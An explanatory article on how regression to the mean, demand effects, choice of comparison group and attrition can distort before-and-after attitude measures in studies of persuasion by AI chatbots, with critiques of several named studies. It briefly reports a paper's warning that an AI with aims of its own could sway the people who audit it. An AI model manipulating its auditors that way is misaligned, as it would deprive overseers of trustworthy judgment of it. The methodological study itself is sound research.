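# Confounds in before-and-after attitude measures from studies of human-AI interaction

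## What a before-and-after attitude measure records

In a before-and-after attitude measure, or pre-post measure, researchers ask people the same question before and after an event and treat the difference between the two answers as change. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, call this the most common method in published work on persuasion by large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Things other than the cause under study can also change the second answer, and these are called confounds.

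The sessions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, are typical. A participant receives a random political issue, rates her agreement with a stance on it from 0 to 100, and types a few lines explaining her rating. She then exchanges messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade her of a fixed position. She can stop after two turns and can have at most ten; the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, she rates her agreement again on the same scale. If her rating was 40 before and 52 after, the natural reading is that the chatbot moved her opinion by 12 points.

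Depending on the question, the measures in this research record one of four kinds of outcome: attitudes, beliefs, trust or wellbeing. An attitude is how far someone favours or opposes a policy, a party or a group. A belief is what someone takes to be true, so evidence can support or refute it. A belief can easily change while the attitude stays the same. For example, someone who believes that foreign aid takes 20 percent of the US federal budget can learn that it takes about 1 percent and still oppose it. Trust is a willingness to rely on something, here usually the chatbot. Since the conversation also gives the person evidence about the chatbot, a rise in trust after good answers may be ordinary learning. Wellbeing covers how people feel and how they think their lives are going. It shifts with sleep, work and company, so a change over several weeks has far more possible causes than a change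 of opinion over nine minutes.

People use these measurements in arguments about AI safety, and the results can support either side. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training moved people by 15.9 points, which sounds alarming. They also found that giving the chatbot personal information about its target added less than half a point, which undercuts a common fear about tailored propaganda. The contrast is sharper in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers. They warn that an AI with aims of its own could sway the people who audit it. In the conversations they followed up, the AI's effect was 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points five to ten months later. People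 can cite the first figure to argue that AI influence is dangerous or the second to argue that it is tolerable. Judging which figure is better evidence, and for what, requires knowing what goes into such a number.

### The parts of an observed change

It helps to write the change as a sum:

*observed change = lasting change + temporary change + demand effect + regression to the mean + effect of being asked twice + outside events*

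The measured difference also includes random error, though this mostly averages out in a large group. Only lasting and temporary change are changes in what people think.

The table below defines each term and gives its value in an invented study. In the study, a researcher asks a large sample to rate a policy and keeps only the people who answered below 50, whose average rating is 30. The researcher assigns each of them by coin toss to a chatbot that argues for the policy or one that chats about gardening. They all rate the policy again the next morning, after an evening news item that favoured it. In a real study, the researcher would see only the bottom row.

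| Term | Meaning | Persuasion group | Gardening group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | A shift in opinion that is still there months later | +2 | 0 |
| Temporary change | A shift in opinion that fades over hours, days or weeks | +5 | 0 |
| Demand effect | A change in answers because participants guess what the researcher expects | +2 | 0 |
| Regression to the mean | The tendency of people selected for extreme first scores to score nearer the average the second time | +3 | +3 |
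| Being asked twice | A change that the first question itself causes | −1 | −1 |
| Outside events | Anything else that happens between the two ratings | +1 | +1 |
| **Observed change** | | **+12** | **+3** |

The researcher would report a shift of 12 points if she had no gardening group, but she subtracts that group's 3-point shift and reports 9. This is the treatment effect, which is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average in a randomly assigned comparison group.

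Subtracting one group's average change from the other's works because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Both groups can be expected to contain the same share of people who happened to answer unusually low the first time, and both answered the same opening question and lived through the same news. These effects have the same expected size in each group, so they cancel on average. Randomisation is useful because the researcher does not need to know how large the effects are, or even to have thought of them.

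The control conversation does not remove effects that come with the treatment itself. Nine minutes of argument for a policy give a participant a fair idea of what the study is about and which way the researcher expects her to move, while a chat about gardening does not. The 2 points from demand effects therefore stay in the treatment effect, along with 7 points of real change, of which only 2 will last. The follow-up to the debating contest is similarly ambiguous. Eleven points disappeared between the first measurement and the later one, but that alone does not show how much was real opinion that faded and how much was politeness.

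Expectations and novelty can also confound the measure. An expectation effect is a change caused by what participants were led to believe about the AI, whatever it did. Subtracting the comparison group's change doesn't remove this effect if only one group holds the belief. A novelty effect is a response to a tool being new, and it changes as people get used to the tool. Whether subtraction removes it depends on what the comparison group does instead. Hackenburg and colleagues had their comparison group chat with an AI about a non-political topic, so both groups had the experience of talking to a machine. If the comparison group had done nothing, the effect of that experience would have counted as part of the persuasion.

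Attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement, can bias the result even if nobody's answer changes. This happens when the groups lose different people. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses with each missing second rating replaced by that person's first, which assumes that the dropouts' attitudes had not changed, and the main results held.

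### Points, percentage points and SD units

Researchers usually call one point on a 0–100 scale a percentage point, which is easy to confuse with the same phrase used for shares of people. In the invented study, a 9-point effect means that the average rating moved by nine hundredths of the scale. Everyone could have moved 9 points, or one person in five could have moved 45 while the rest did not move. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI conversation raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, meaning that about 20 more people in every hundred signed.

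Not every scale runs to 100, so researchers also express effects in standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. If ratings of the policy in the whole population have an SD of 25 points, the invented 9-point effect is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 SD. In the petition experiments, which measured attitudes on seven-point scales, the effects were 0.15 standardised units on support for the petition and 0.18 on support for the organisation behind it. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, an effect of 0.15 SD would be just under 4 points.

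The choice of standard deviation can change how large an effect looks. The invented study kept only opponents of the policy, whose first answers all lie below 50. If their standard deviation is 12 rather than 25, the same 9 points become 0.75 SD instead of 0.36 SD, and a modest effect looks large although nobody has moved any further.

### Why ask beforehand at all

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a researcher could skip the first rating and compare only the second ones. Survey researchers call this a post-only design, and it was long the default in political science. Including a first rating makes the comparison more precise. People start from very different places, and those differences can hide a small effect. If first and second ratings correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance in the second. At a correlation of 0.8 that is 36 percent,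 so roughly 360 people can give the same precision as 1,000 without a first rating.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues define the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' second ratings, and they adjust for the first ratings to make the estimate more precise. A study of this kind collects ratings before and after, but its conclusion does not depend on the raw change between them.

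Answering the first question may affect people's later answers. It may alert them to the topic and to considerations they would otherwise have missed, make them want to answer consistently, or help them guess the study's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these concerns in six studies. Designs that asked twice tended to give the same results as designs that asked once, with much better precision. They recommended these designs to other researchers. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, cite a count of 83 peer-reviewed studies that used the 2021 paper to justify asking twice, all within four years.

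Liu and Zhang point out that when every participant answers the same opening question, its average effect may plausibly be equal in all groups. If so, it cancels when the groups are compared, like the −1 in the table. They add that the design alone cannot establish this equality. The opening question is a bigger problem if it changes how far the treatment can move people. Someone who has just typed out her reasons for opposing a policy may become more resistant when the chatbot starts to argue, while the same question has no effect on someone who goes on to discuss gardening.

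The Solomon four-group design can detect whether answering the opening question affects the results. Half the participants answer the question at the start, and everyone answers it at the end. The researcher randomly assigns the treatment within each half, then estimates its effect separately in each. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the opening question changed the treatment's effect. Comparing the two untreated groups shows the effect of the question alone.

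*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) used essentially this layout for three classic political science experiments. For three more, it used a related layout in which each person sees two wordings of a question. The 13,163 American participants came from three survey panels, and each took part in all six experiments, four with a first measure and two without. In one experiment, people were told that foreign aid is about 1 percent of the federal budget and then asked whether they supported spending on it. In the panel recruited by random sampling, that fact raised support by 8.9 points on a 0–100 scale among people who had not answered the question beforehand, and by 6.5 points among those who had.

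In 16 of 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller when people had answered first. The average reduction was 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.5 to 28.5. This contradicts the 2021 finding of no difference, but the newer result deserves more weight because it rests on nearly ten times as much data, enough to detect a distortion of this size. Asking first also cut the standard error, the typical chance error of an estimate, by about half. The paper therefore still recommends asking first for most purposes. A later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, keeps both conclusions.

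Why the effects shrink is less clear. The obvious explanation is that people want to be consistent, but Jordan and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive. The effects shrank by about 54 percent among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and by about 2 percent among the rest. However, the treatment itself affects who reports this correctly, which could produce the same pattern even if people had no wish to be consistent. Putting more survey content between the two questions did not reduce the shrinkage.

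If anything, this suggests that studies of chatbots underestimate effects. The size of the underestimate is unknown, because the treatments in these survey experiments were a sentence or two, or a change of wording, and none involved a conversation or asked people to write out their reasons first.

If the averages did carry over, the value of the first question would depend on what the researcher wants to know. Asking first would be better for detecting whether there is any effect, because an effect that shrinks by a fifth while its standard error halves is 1.6 times as large relative to that error. For estimating the size of the effect, the better design depends on sample size. With a first question, a true effect of 10 points would show up as 8, and adding participants would not correct the error. Let *s* be the standard error without a first question. The two designs have equal average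 squared error when *s*² = 2² + (*s*/2)², which gives *s* of about 2.3 points. With a spread of 25 points, a post-only study reaches that precision at roughly 235 people per group. With larger groups, the post-only study would estimate a 10-point effect more accurately.

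## Comparison groups and regression to the mean

Regression to the mean happens because a rating reflects both settled opinion and chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading of the question. When someone gives an extreme rating, chance is more likely than usual to have moved it in that direction, and it probably won't have the same effect next time.

Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, illustrates regression to the mean with the pulses of 185 students, each measured by two classmates during the same class. The average was about 73 beats per minute. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second. Students whose second reading was in that range averaged 65 on the first, so nothing that happened between the readings could explain both results.

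The size of the shift depends on the test-retest correlation *r*, which measures how closely second ratings track first ratings when nobody tries to change them. Suppose that ratings average *m*, and that a share *r* of their variance comes from settled opinion and the rest from chance. If someone first scored *x*, the best estimate of her settled opinion lies between *x* and the average, at *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). Chance is as likely to push her up as down the second time, so this is also her expected second rating with no treatment at all:

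*expected second rating = m + r(x − m)*

If answers average 50 and the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, someone who first answered 90 has an expected second answer of 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82. A researcher who had shown her a chatbot in between could easily attribute the 8-point drop to the chatbot.

The formula assumes that the average and spread of ratings stay the same, and that expected second ratings rise with first ratings in a straight line. Real data can depart from these assumptions a good deal, so the formula's results are best read as rough estimates. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* reports on 34 people with poor physical health scores in the control group of a coaching study. Their first scores averaged 36.65, against 53.12 for the whole sample, and the correlation was 0.742. The formula predicts that their average would rise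 by 4.2 points, but it rose by 8.3.

Regression becomes a problem when researchers use the first rating to decide whom to study or which treatment to give them. A study that recruits strong believers selects people whose ratings will tend to fall anyway. Bland suggests measuring everyone twice beforehand, using one rating to select people and the other as the baseline. A randomised comparison group also works. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), conspiracy believers' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after an AI argued against it, and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat.

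The risk is greater when researchers use the first rating to choose which way to argue. If high raters hear arguments for going lower and low raters hear arguments for going higher, regression moves both groups in the direction of the arguments. Chance alone then produces shifts in both directions, which would normally be good evidence of persuasion.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. In the conformity experiments they criticised, people rated faces, saw a group's ratings, and later rated the faces again. Because the rating scale has ends, a face that someone rated highly was more likely to receive a lower group rating. Yu and Chen had 13 students rate 280 faces twice, half an hour apart, without showing them the group ratings. The standard analysis still found that the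 students' ratings had moved towards the group's (*p* < 0.001). This apparent conformity disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings, or adjusted for the first rating statistically.

### A chatbot that argued against the first answer

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, let the first rating determine the direction almost completely. In a Hong Kong laboratory, 53 young adults judged eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), spoke aloud for five minutes with a chatbot that replied in text, and rated the scenario again.

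In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was 5. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight scenarios again.

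Only 26 of those 47 had experienced persuasion in both directions. Among them, the average for scenarios in the leniency condition fell from 7.49 to 7.10 immediately and to 6.97 two weeks later. The average for scenarios in the strictness condition rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The control scenarios averaged 5.40, 5.40 and 5.37 at the same three points. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values, and that the effect persisted and strengthened.

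The formula for estimating the effect of regression without any persuasion requires an average and a correlation. The 47 people's first ratings averaged 6.06, though Teng and colleagues do not specify which scenarios this covers. They also do not report the correlation, so it has to come from other studies.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) is a reasonable guide to how stable ratings are when taken a week or more apart. In the study, 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five, then judged them again six to eight days later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66 overall and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across dilemmas. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale.

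People who answer again after a few minutes can remember what they said, so the correlation between their two ratings should be higher. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken persuasion by AI, measured opinions on an 11-point scale. In its comparison group, the standard deviations were 2.50 for the first rating, 2.72 for the second and 0.92 for the change, which implies a correlation of (2.50² + 2.72² − 0.92²) ÷ (2 × 2.50 × 2.72), or about 0.94.

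The table applies the formula to the two starting points in the moral judgment study, with an average of 6.06.

| | Leniency condition | Strictness condition |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 7.49 | 3.19 |
| Expected from regression alone, *r* = 0.94 | 7.40 | 3.36 |
| Expected from regression alone, *r* = 0.8 | 7.20 | 3.76 |
| Expected from regression alone, *r* = 0.66 | 7.00 | 4.17 |
| Expected from regression alone, *r* = 0.5 | 6.78 | 4.63 |
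| **Actual rating after five minutes** | **7.10** | **4.44** |
| **Actual rating after two weeks** | **6.97** | **4.67** |

If the correlation over five minutes was near 0.94, regression to the mean explains less than a quarter of the immediate change in either direction. If it was 0.66 over two weeks, regression explains nearly all of the lasting shift towards leniency and about two thirds of the lasting shift towards strictness. Among all 47 people, ratings in the leniency condition fell by 0.67 points over two weeks, and regression would account for 0.48 of that.

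These shares depend on the average as well as the correlation. The 26 people in the table may have had a lower average than the full group, since each gave at least one low rating. With their control average of 5.40 instead of 6.06, and a correlation of 0.66, regression would explain more than the entire two-week shift towards leniency but only half of the shift towards strictness. The formula also simplifies by treating every scenario and every participant as having the same average, although the eight scenarios had similar averages in a pilot study.

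Regression could also explain why the effect seemed to grow. As people forget their first answers, the correlation between their first and later ratings falls, and later ratings move closer to the average. The control scenarios show signs of this. Teng and colleagues calculated each participant's change as a proportion of the first rating, and in the control condition, the standard deviation of these proportions rose from 0.093 after five minutes to 0.304 after two weeks.

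### Why the control average stayed still

The control average would stay steady even with regression to the mean, so its steadiness isn't evidence against regression. Suppose the average is 5.5, the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.66, and someone rates two control scenarios 3 and 8. Her expected second ratings are 3.85 and 7.15. Both have moved 0.85 points towards the middle, and their average is still 5.5. In the persuasion condition, Teng and colleagues separated the high ratings from the low ones, so the same movements show up as two effects, a rise in the low ratings and a fall in the high ones.

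Their overall persuasion index has the same weakness. For persuaded scenarios, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so a low rating that rises and a high rating that falls both add to the score. For control scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression mostly cancels out. The index was higher for persuaded scenarios both immediately (0.087 against −0.020) and after two weeks (0.158 against 0.030), but regression alone would produce a gap in this direction.

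Having every participant experience both conditions helps with regression to the mean only if the researcher analyses both conditions in the same way. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain trials, recommends such designs because regression should affect both conditions similarly.

Teng and colleagues ran a supplementary analysis that they say excludes regression to the mean. They divided the control scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each group with the persuaded scenarios that started on the same side. Over the five-minute conversation, the persuaded ratings changed more than the control ratings in both directions (*p* = 0.045 for leniency and *p* = 0.008 for strictness).

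This is the right comparison, and it makes a real immediate effect likely, at least for strictness. The result for leniency is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level. The two sets may also have started at different distances from the average, despite the split. If the persuaded scenarios began at 7.5 and the high controls at 7.0, for example, the persuaded ones would regress further. Adjusting for the exact first rating would correct for this.

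The two-week analysis compares the second rating with the third and leaves out the first. High control ratings fell over this period (*p* = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take the difference between these two patterns (*p* = 0.033) as evidence that persuasion lasted.

The chatbot's effect seems to have shrunk, because the controls were catching up with the persuaded ratings. If the persuasion had lasted in full, the persuaded ratings should have regressed further, along with the controls. For strictness, the low controls also drifted upwards, but the difference between conditions was not significant (*p* = 0.120). How much of either effect remained after two weeks is unknown. The existing data could give a much better answer through a comparison of first and third ratings,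 with the controls split in the same way and an adjustment for the first rating.

The problem also affects a comparison with human influence. Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast ordinary social influence, citing an experiment in which conformity faded within about three days. But Yu and Chen note that this experiment controlled for regression to the mean, which eliminated an apparent effect at three months. The two-week changes in moral judgment have not been corrected in this way.

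Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which offers a weak check for regression to the mean. The immorality rating determined which way the chatbot argued, so the punishment ratings should regress less, but still somewhat, because the two ratings are related. The persuasion index for punishment was significantly higher than the control index immediately (*p* = 0.026), but not after two weeks (*p* = 0.624). This fits the idea that regression inflated the lasting effect on immorality, but it also fits Teng and colleagues' explanation that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings.

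They also say that participants were unaware of the influence, since participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Those ratings do not show whether anyone noticed an attempt to persuade them. With only 26 people in the two-way comparison, the size of the effects would be uncertain even without regression to the mean.

A simpler design would choose the direction of persuasion without looking at the first rating. *The AI's Poker Face* made direction an experimental condition, so people could hear arguments for either side whatever their starting opinion. On its scale from "not far enough" to "too far", the average opinion moved 1.13 points towards "not far enough" in one persuasion group and 0.18 towards "too far" in the other. The comparison group moved 0.22 towards "not far enough". Subtracting the comparison group's shift gives effects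 of 0.91 and 0.40, and regression to the mean has no built-in tendency to favour the chatbot's side.

### What the comparison group does instead

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, finds that researchers treat attitude change as strong evidence of persuasion whether they measure it within people or between groups. A difference between groups is better evidence, but its interpretation depends on what the comparison group did.

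With random assignment, every comparison condition below removes regression to the mean and the other effects that both groups share, but the conditions differ in what else they remove.

| Comparison condition | What else it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | Does using the AI change answers at all? |
| Waiting list | Some effects of signing up and being monitored | Is using the AI now better than waiting for it? |
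| Unrelated chat with the same AI | The time spent and the experience of talking to an AI | Does the AI's argument persuade? |
| Static text with the same information | The effect of the information itself | Does conversation add anything to reading? |
| Human partner | The general effect of discussing the topic | Does the AI persuade more than a person does? |

A no-contact group requires few resources, but it leaves any novelty effect in the result. Therapy trials commonly use a waiting list, but people on the list may improve too. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of AI therapy for social anxiety, the waiting-list group improved by 0.54 SD. A chat on an unrelated topic is a better comparison for studying persuasion, but it doesn't show whether a leaflet would have worked as well as the persuasive chat.

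*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. The researchers asked 1,297 parents how likely they were to vaccinate their child against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. About a week later, one group received no message, another read government health materials, and two talked to chatbots that encouraged vaccination, one in the model's usual style and the other in short conversational replies. Parents in the last three groups spent at least three minutes reading or chatting.

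Compared with no message, the usual chatbot raised parents' intentions by 0.48 SD, the conversational one by 0.33 SD, and the government text by 0.53 SD. A study that compared the chatbots only with no message would have correctly found that they persuade parents, while a study that compared them only with the text would have correctly found no advantage to using them. These findings are somewhat uncertain, because 39 and 33 people in the chatbot groups opened the second survey but left before answering the main question, against 9 in the text group. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically.

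They also describe an earlier American trial in which a chatbot did outperform a government brochure. Parents spent much longer with the chatbot, so the advantage may have come from the extra time.

Other studies find that conversation is more persuasive than a single message. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations to 200-word persuasive messages from the same models. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a gain of about 3 to 4 points on the 100-point scale. But a nine-minute conversation can also contain far more information than 200 words, so the comparison does not separate the effect of dialogue from that of additional arguments.

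In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with one message that the AI had tailored to the participant's stated reasons for believing the theory. The message produced an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect (95 percent credible interval, 58 to 101 percent). Back-and-forth dialogue may therefore add something, but most of the effect occurs without it.

None of these studies gave readers exactly the information that the conversations contained. A closer test would turn the AI's arguments from each conversation into a text and give it to another participant with similar views. Any remaining difference would come from taking part in the exchange, including the chance to raise objections and get answers.

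A human partner is a demanding comparison because people can persuade too. If the AI and the human each moved opinion by 10 points, the difference would be zero even though both were persuasive. In the contest with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had an advantage, but coached experts could tie with it when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests the AI's lead came largely from how much information it could deliver in the time available.

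## Do participants answer to please the researcher?

Comparing a persuaded group with a group that had an unrelated chat leaves demand effects in the result, because only the persuaded group can tell which way the researcher expects answers to move. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people in experiments try to work out what the experiment is for. He called all the cues that might tell them "demand characteristics". These include the recruitment notice, campus rumours and the procedure itself. Participants who want to be good subjects then behave in the way they think will confirm the hypothesis.

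Answering to please the researcher can bias a result only if participants notice a cue, guess the hypothesis correctly, want to help, and can work out which answer would help. Suppose that a third of participants guess correctly, half of those want to help, and each helper moves their answer by 10 points. The average then moves by ⅓ × ½ × 10, or about 1.7 points. If nine in ten guess correctly because a chatbot has been arguing with them, the average moves by 4.5 points with the other numbers unchanged.

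Demand effects differ from social desirability bias, in which people give answers that make them look good, whatever the researcher expects. The two are hard to separate in studies of conspiracy theories because the answer the researcher hopes for is also the more respectable one.

### Telling people the hypothesis

If participants try to please researchers, then telling them the hypothesis should strengthen the expected result. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read a version that emphasised free speech, which tends to make people more willing to allow the rally. Before the article, participants were randomly assigned to receive no information about the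 study's purpose, a hint, or the full hypothesis.

After each experiment, participants tried to pick out the hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Reading the hypothesis beforehand raised the share who got it right by 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and by 19 points in an experiment about partisan news, but the treatment effects stayed about the same. The same was true when Mummolo and Peterson told one group to expect a positive effect and another a negative one.

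This test is less sensitive than the sample size suggests. If everyone who newly understood the hypothesis had moved their answer by 10 points, the average would have moved by only 1.4 to 1.9 points, which is hard to detect in a survey of about 1,400 people.

Mummolo and Peterson therefore tried a stronger incentive, offering some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the offer increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about military force and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference in two samples from a survey company, where fewer people could identify the hypothesis even after reading it. So some people can produce a demand effect, but they seem to do so only when paid.

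Participants might also guess the hypothesis without any help, and 33 percent did, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. To see whether these people inflate results, Mummolo and Peterson checked how those who guessed correctly in their first experiment answered in the second. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among them than among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real and entirely due to demand, it would have inflated the overall effect by 2 to 3 points.

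One objection is that these surveys show little sign of demand effects because people barely read them. A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), attributes this view to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson also mention inattention as a possible explanation, since many participants could not identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. If inattention does protect surveys from demand effects, it won't protect chatbot studies, because nobody can type several sensible replies to an argument without noticing what the argument is.

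Newer experiments weaken the objection. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, another website for paid participants. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their plans before seeing the data. The experiments were a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an intervention on attitudes towards a group, and in each one a random group learned the hypothesis. Learning it changed participants' beliefs about what the study was testing, but Woodley and colleagues found no evidence that it changed their answers or behaviour. The third experiment is the most similar to a study of AI persuasion, because it was designed to change attitudes and participants could easily see that.

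Evidence from psychology more broadly is less reassuring. Coles and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 effect sizes from 52 studies that manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a 0.46 SD shift away from the hypothesis to a 0.89 SD shift towards it. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with that spread, about a quarter are shifts away from the hypothesis and about a fifth are shifts of more than 0.5 SD towards it.

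The null results from online surveys fall within this range, so they don't contradict the meta-analysis. Demand effects may be weak in anonymous online studies. Most chatbot experiments recruit from the same websites, which is a reason to expect small demand effects in them too, but the range is wide enough that a researcher should check.

### Pushing answers in both directions

Another way to check is to push answers up in one group and down in another, and see how far apart they end up. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this with about 19,000 participants across 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. In the weak version, the researchers told participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to choose a higher amount than they normally would, or a lower one. In the strong version, they told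 participants that a higher or lower choice would do the researchers a favour.

Telling participants what the researchers expected (the weak wording) had little influence, while a direct request (the strong wording) had much more. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 SD with the weak wording and 0.6 SD with the strong wording, according to the World Bank blog post about the study, *more experimenter demand effects*. Most of the gaps with the weak wording were not distinguishable from zero.

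The same method can set bounds on the size of a treatment effect. In this invented example, each number is the drop in belief after either a persuasive chat or an unrelated one.

| | Researchers say they expect a larger fall | Researchers say they expect a smaller fall |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 16 | 11 |
| Unrelated chat | 3 | 0 |

The smallest effect consistent with these results is 11 − 3 = 8 points, which assumes that demand inflated the chatbot's apparent effect as much as possible. The largest is 16 − 0 = 16 points. A researcher could then report that the chatbot lowers belief by at least 8 points, even allowing for demand.

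These limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that people, on average, do not do the opposite of what researchers ask. In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) found that only about 5 percent did. The second is that the deliberate push is at least as strong as any pressure already in the study. This is doubtful when a chatbot argues for several minutes, because the conversation may be a stronger cue than one sentence about the researchers' expectations. The strong wording is safer, but it can make the limits too wide to be useful. In the earlier version, the limits on how much performance pay increased effort ran from 0.25 to 1.35 SD.

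The 2017 version also has some evidence that attentive people respond more to these pushes, which again suggests that engaged chatbot users could be more susceptible than typical survey-takers. The World Bank post notes that the stakes were tiny and that participants never met the researchers. People who spend weeks in a trial and have regular contact with those running it may care more about pleasing them.

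Experimenter demand seems unlikely to reverse a clear result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could reverse a result by pushing two conditions in opposite directions. In one task, 236 students stated how much they would pay for a chance of winning $10. People usually overpay for a small chance and underpay for a large one. When asked as a favour to go lower, the students still offered 74 cents too much for a one-in-ten chance, worth $1 on average. When asked to go higher, they still offered $2.89 too little for a nine-in-ten chance.

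But in larger online samples, the same tactic produced a statistically significant difference in a task where earlier research had found none. An effect of 10 points on a 100-point scale is therefore much less open to this criticism than an effect of one or two points.

### Conspiracy beliefs with and without facts

The experiments in *Just the Facts* allow a closer look at demand effects in AI persuasion. In the first, Costello and colleagues asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. An AI summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis includes the 1,290 people who described a conspiracy theory, rated it at least 50 and completed the study. They had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, then rated the same sentence again.

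In the standard version, the researchers told participants that the study was about how humans and AI engage with complicated topics, and that the AI was neutral. In fact, they had instructed the AI to persuade people out of the theory. Seven other versions each changed one feature. The last column of the table adjusts for first ratings, so it differs slightly from a simple subtraction.

| Version | People | Fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% credible interval) |
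|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 | |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| AI argues without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
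| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| First rating comes before the participant gives evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |

The bottom two rows cover problems with the measure. If the rated sentence includes a participant's evidence, she might lower her rating because one detail was wrong, even if she still believes the theory. Explaining her evidence just before the first rating could also change that rating. Neither problem seems to have mattered much.

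Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one. In that version, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories and feelings. In 91 percent of these conversations, it used its first message to ask participants to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

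The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a persuasive conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23 percent finished below it after the persuasive conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after the unrelated chat. More people dropped out of the persuasive group (5.1 percent against 2.4 percent), but even if none of the dropouts changed their beliefs, the difference between the groups would only shrink from 13.2 to 12.5 points.

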